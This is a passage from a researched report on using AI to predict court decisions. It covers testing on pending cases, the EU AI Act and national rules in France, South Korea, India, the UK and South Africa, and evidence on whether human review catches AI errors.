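Medvedeva and McBride consider a test on undecided cases the most dependable protection against flawed results. The developer collects documents from pending cases, records the predictions and compares them with the judgments when they arrive. One research group has run a regularly updated website, JURI SAYS, that predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in real time.

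Before the test begins, the developer should fix the model version, the prompt, the pass mark and the rule for selecting cases. The test should include every case that fits the rule, such as all appeals filed in one court between January and June. Each prediction should go into a dated record that nobody can edit. The parties and judges should not see the predictions, because seeing "allowed, 90%" might lead a lawyer to settle or influence a judge. The developer must also report cases that the parties settle or withdraw.

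The trial must be large enough to include many cases with the rare outcome. With 400 appeals and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. But if courts reverse 10.7% of rulings, as in the Chinese data, only about 43 of the 400 appeals will end in reversal. If a system finds 67% of those, the margin is 14 points, so its true rate could be only about 53%.

The main drawback of testing on pending cases is the wait, since Strasbourg cases can take years. Early results come from cases that finish quickly, which may be easier. By the time the rest are decided, the developer may have replaced the model, and the new version would have to be tested on a new set of pending cases because it may have trained on the rulings from the first set.

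A court that can't run such a trial could choose a task that is easier to test. Kapoor and colleagues describe a system at the US Social Security Administration that checks benefits decisions for common mistakes, such as failing to address a medical claim. Everything it needs is in the claim and the decision, so a lawyer can verify each warning the same day.

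## What rules and safeguards govern use in courts and legal practice?

Most AI tools that courts have adopted do work that staff can check, such as transcribing hearings or finding precedents, and few predict outcomes. The rules that would apply to prediction are mostly new, postponed or still in draft, and nearly all rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes.

### What courts use now

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a public list of software that justice systems use or are testing. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, mostly European, and sorts the 51 added in 2025 by purpose. Many tools appear in more than one row.

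| Purpose | Tools added in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision support, such as summarising texts or calculating scales for sentences | 33 |
| Information and assistance, such as chatbots | 25 |
| Sorting cases and automating workflow | 14 |
| Removing names from documents | 11 |
| Document search and review | 9 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | 5 |
| Online dispute resolution | 3 |
| Prediction of litigation outcomes | 2 |

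One of the two prediction tools is a Bulgarian model trained on anonymised decisions that judges selected. It looks for recurring patterns, analyses cases and drafts court documents. CEPEJ gives no accuracy figures for it. The selected decisions may differ from the courts' ordinary decisions, so testing the model on similarly selected decisions could overstate its accuracy.

The figure of two may be too low. A tool that calculates a sentence from past cases does much the same job as one that predicts the sentence, but CEPEJ would probably list it under decision support. The list also depends largely on what national contacts report, so it is likely to miss software that law firms use privately. CEPEJ has had no reports of courts letting software decide cases without human supervision.

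China's courts have gone further than most in using automated tools. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe national and local projects there that find similar cases and, in some settings, draft judgments. They report that US courts are more cautious, partly because of concerns about early tools that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts (Annex III). The Act doesn't mention outcome prediction by name, but a program that predicts or recommends the outcome of a pending appeal for a judge would almost certainly count as high-risk.

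The category depends on who uses the model. The Act would treat a prediction model as high-risk if the High Court judge in the bus driver's case used it. If the driver's lawyer used the same model to advise her on settling, this part of the list would not apply, because the lawyer isn't acting for a court. This part also covers systems used in a similar way in arbitration or mediation.

Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including ones that only do preparatory work. It also exempts software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A supplier might use this exemption for a tool that compares finished draft judgments with past rulings,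 even though such a tool needs a prediction model.

The table lists the main duties and how they might apply to a model that predicts appeals.

| Article | Duty | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible | Testing on finished judgments would be hard to defend if judges will use the tool before a hearing |
| 12 | Record events automatically | The log could show which version of the model produced each prediction |
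| 13 | State the system's accuracy and the known conditions that affect it | The instructions could give separate results for long files |
| 14 | Let people understand, oversee and override the system | A judge must be able to ignore the prediction |
| 15 | Keep accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at an appropriate level | The supplier must deal with errors and inconsistencies in the input |
| 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights before use | A court would ask who suffers when the model is wrong |

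These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

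The EU AI Act has banned some crime prediction systems since February 2025. The ban covers predictions that a person will commit an offence, so it does not apply to predictions of court rulings.

### The European charter and France's ban on profiling judges

CEPEJ adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. It sets out five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. An appendix sorts possible uses by how much caution they need. It lists better search of case law as a use to encourage, and "anticipating court decisions" as one that courts should consider only after further scientific study.

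Research since then gives little reason to move prediction to a more permissive group. Few of the papers Medvedeva and McBride surveyed tested real forecasting, and most later studies have also used finished judgments.

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of March 2019 bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison.

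A French developer may still predict the outcome of an appeal from its facts, but cannot give the model each judge's record, which Lera and colleagues did for US courts. The ban protects judges from public rankings and makes it harder for litigants to look for a favourable judge. However, it also restricts using the same data to show that a judge treats similar cases differently, and its wording makes no exception for researchers.

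### South Korea

South Korea has made the clearest commitment to AI in sentencing. According to Oh (2026), its Supreme Court adopted a staged roadmap for judicial AI in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Four months earlier, an advisory panel had recommended introducing AI gradually in criminal trials and sentencing. According to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025), the panel's conditions were that the technology be verified as fair and reliable and that judges make the final review.

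The courts budgeted 6.6 billion won for the sentencing project in 2026 but had not chosen a contractor or spent any of the money by September, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained (최, 2026, *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*).

A separate project supports judges' research. The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* describes an in-house platform, still under evaluation, that searches every ruling since 2013. The next stage would summarise complaints, briefs and replies. The project plan covers 7.24 million case records, including judgments, complaints and briefs.

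Such a collection could remove an obstacle to forecasting research because it pairs the parties' documents with the rulings that followed. It also contains a lot of personal information. 최 reports that the court administration did not carry out a separate privacy assessment, on the grounds that a 2022 review of its electronic litigation system had found no problems.

Oh argues that Korean prediction research isn't ready to support these plans, because lawyers and engineers have worked separately. None of the studies in Oh's review was co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and none of the legal papers evaluated a Korean model. Oh recommends predicting guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence in separate stages, since each raises a different legal question.

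### India

India's draft rules would ban courts from using outcome prediction. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment on 3 June, generally support the responsible adoption of AI, but under regulation 16, tools assisting court processes "shall not be deployed for dispute-outcome prediction". Regulation 20 would also ban scoring people on their likely future behaviour, such as reoffending, which is one of the tasks on Korea's roadmap.

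The scope of the ban on prediction is unclear. Regulation 20 allows AI output on "adjudicative or sentencing questions" if a judge treats it as advice and evaluates the matter independently. A program apparently may therefore advise that an appeal should fail, but may not predict that it will. The same model could do either from the same case file. The wording of the instructions would matter in practice as well as in law, because GPT-4o's answers changed when Posner and Saran asked it to predict judges' votes instead of deciding a case.

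The draft also requires several checks:

- An impact assessment before approval must cover the quality and representativeness of the training data and the risk of error.
- The authority in charge may order a trial in a controlled setting, but does not have to.
- The courts must audit every system at least once a year. They must do this in-house, without giving outsiders the code or datasets.

The last rule protects confidential records but prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. A public summary of the test design and results would reduce that problem.

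The Supreme Court of India extended the comment period on its draft AI regulations to 15 July in a second notice (2026). The association of lawyers entitled to file cases in the Court urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to Jagran's report on AI in Indian courts (2026).

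Some courts have set their own rules. In April, the Punjab and Haryana High Court barred judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT to draft judgments or do legal research, according to LatestLaws' *'Judicial Reasoning cannot be Outsourced to AI'* (2026). The ban is stricter than the national draft, which permits research tools with prior approval.

### The United Kingdom and South Africa

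So far, the UK's plans for AI in courts do not include predicting outcomes. The UK Government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a press release of 9 June 2026, announces AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Developers must first test them in a controlled setting. Judges also plan to use a tool that identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes a separate live transcription pilot.

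The courts service for England and Wales says AI may in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making but will not replace judges in making final decisions (O'Reilly, 2026, *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*). Its nine principles include reliability, explanations that people can understand, and a way to contest a system's output, but they set no minimum accuracy. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the government to evaluate the Crown Court pilot thoroughly and publish the results, the Law Gazette reports.

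South Africa's policy on judges' use of AI is still a draft. A judicial conference in July 2026 asked a committee to complete it and called for clear lists of permitted and prohibited uses. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that in October a High Court judge said concerns about governance and data security had led to further work. Until the policy is finished, general rules apply. AI Justice Atlas' *South Africa* lists the lawyers' code of conduct, criminal procedure rules and data protection law.

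### What lawyers have to do

Lawyers' duties have developed mainly in response to invented citations. In a South African case described by Mawson, lawyers applying for leave to appeal cited nine cases, only two of which existed. The judge ordered the attorneys to pay the costs of the extra hearings themselves and referred the matter to their regulator. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty to lawyers who use generative AI.

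India's draft would require a signed declaration whenever a party or lawyer uses AI to prepare a document for the court. The person who files the document would be fully responsible for any false content, even if the software produced it. But if the bus driver's lawyer used a prediction only to advise her on a settlement, the lawyer would not have to disclose it, because nothing would be filed.

A duty to verify works less well for predictions than for citations. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but she can't confirm a prediction that the High Court will dismiss an appeal until the court rules. Before then, she can only ask how the system performed on similar files and compare its prediction with her own analysis. Telling a client that dismissal is 90% likely without that background would make the prediction seem more reliable than it is.

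Confidentiality also needs more care in forecasting than in legal research, because a useful forecast may require the whole client file, while a research question can be a single sentence. CEPEJ warns about court staff using public AI tools without authorisation, and a lawyer who uploads witness statements to such a tool takes a similar risk.

### Should a judge see a prediction?

Medvedeva and McBride would not give judges predictions at all. A judge has to decide what the law requires in the case at hand, and a prediction is based only on what courts have tended to do. Law also develops when judges depart from earlier rulings for good reason, but a model trained on those rulings will tend to predict that they won't. If judges follow its predictions, their decisions become training data for the next model and reinforce the old pattern.

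Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the core capabilities of judging, including evaluation and an understanding of social context. This is a strong reason not to replace judges with AI, but a weaker reason not to use AI to inform them, since a statistical table also lacks these capabilities and can still be useful.

Others accept predictions as an aid if a judge reviews them. Strickson and De La Iglesia suggested this use, and Korea's advisory panel took a similar view of AI in sentencing. Judges already weigh briefs and clerks' notes that may be wrong, and the legal system trusts them to do so. A prediction that contradicts a draft judgment might lead the judge to reread a neglected argument. In a South African judgment that Mawson quotes, Judge Ingrid Opperman accepts AI as an assistant but not as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance".

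The argument for wider use of AI is that it could make rulings more consistent and reduce delay. People with similar cases should get similar results, and no judge can remember thousands of rulings. IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports that Justice N V Anjaria of India's Supreme Court said AI could reveal patterns across hundreds of cases but opposed letting it decide an individual case. So many cases are waiting in India's lower courts that delay is itself a serious injustice. Lee Ho-sun, a Korean law professor, told The Korea Times that letting AI deliver conclusions in summary cases would free judges for full trials.

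Reducing delay is a much stronger argument for using AI in transcription, scheduling and search than in prediction, because those three uses can save time without suggesting who should win. The Law Gazette reports that England's most senior judge, the Lady Chief Justice, described the aim as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Consistency is a better argument for prediction than reducing delay is, but a model can also repeat the same error across cases. CEPEJ says there is no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, and that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on its effects.

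Using predictions under review is a reasonable compromise only if judges notice and reject the bad ones.

### Does human review catch the errors?

In an October 2026 survey by South Korea's Supreme Court, 81% of judges said they had come across AI-invented precedents in their cases, according to *판사 81% “AI가 만든 ‘가짜 판례’ 경험”* (김, 2026). In many of those cases, a lawyer had presumably filed the document without checking it properly. The survey can't count invented precedents that judges didn't notice.

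Experiments show that even an irrelevant number can influence a legal decision. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low number. A predicted sentence looks far more relevant than a dice roll, so a judge may find it harder to disregard.

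People don't always follow a system's advice, but they don't reliably improve on it either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

The closest test with a real judge concerned bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. This result may not apply to predictions of appeals.

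Some arithmetic shows why review can fail even when the reviewer catches many errors. Let *e* be the share of predictions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right predictions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review reduces errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the driver's lawyer and her colleagues review 1,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong. They correct 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 60 errors. If they also reject 5% of the 800 right ones, they add 40 errors, and the total falls only from 200 to 180. If they reject 10% instead, they add 80, and the total rises to 220.

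When the judge in the case reviews the prediction, it can influence the ruling that determines whether it was right. Suppose a model agrees with judges in 75% of cases when they can't see its predictions. If judges who see them adopt the predicted outcome in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 75 + 0.4 × 25 = 85%. The extra 10 points come entirely from the model's influence on the judges. A court therefore needs to keep measuring accuracy on cases where the judge did not see the prediction.

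A court could have judges record a provisional view before the software shows its prediction, though none of the rules described here requires this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective ones least.

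Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated output. India's draft is weaker because, although it directs officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, it lets the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing.

Checking AI output works best when the reviewer has something definite to compare it with. In another case that Mawson describes, a judge had ChatGPT reconcile a borrower's car payments with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and said she had checked the result. Anyone with both records can repeat that check. A reviewer has no such records for checking a prediction that an appeal has an 80% chance of failing, so reviewing it properly takes almost as much work as deciding the case.

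### Do any rules cover format, length or truncation?

None of the rules described here specifically requires testing for the effects of document format, length or truncation. The EU Act comes closest. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and Article 13 requires suppliers to disclose known conditions that affect accuracy. An input limit that cuts off half of a judgment is surely such a condition, but a supplier that never tested long documents could say it did not know the effect.

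India's draft says a controlled trial should measure accuracy and reliability, but doesn't specify which documents to test on. A system could do well in a trial on short, clean Supreme Court judgments and then fail on a long, badly scanned district court file. The UK courts service's principle that AI must be "grounded in our own data" comes closer to addressing this, but it doesn't specifically cover damaged or oversized files either.

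Courts can close this gap through their purchase contracts, without new legislation. A contract can require the supplier to state the input limit, warn the user whenever the software drops text, and report accuracy separately for long and badly formatted files. India's draft already requires contracts with private suppliers to include complete technical documentation of a system's architecture, which should reveal the input limit.
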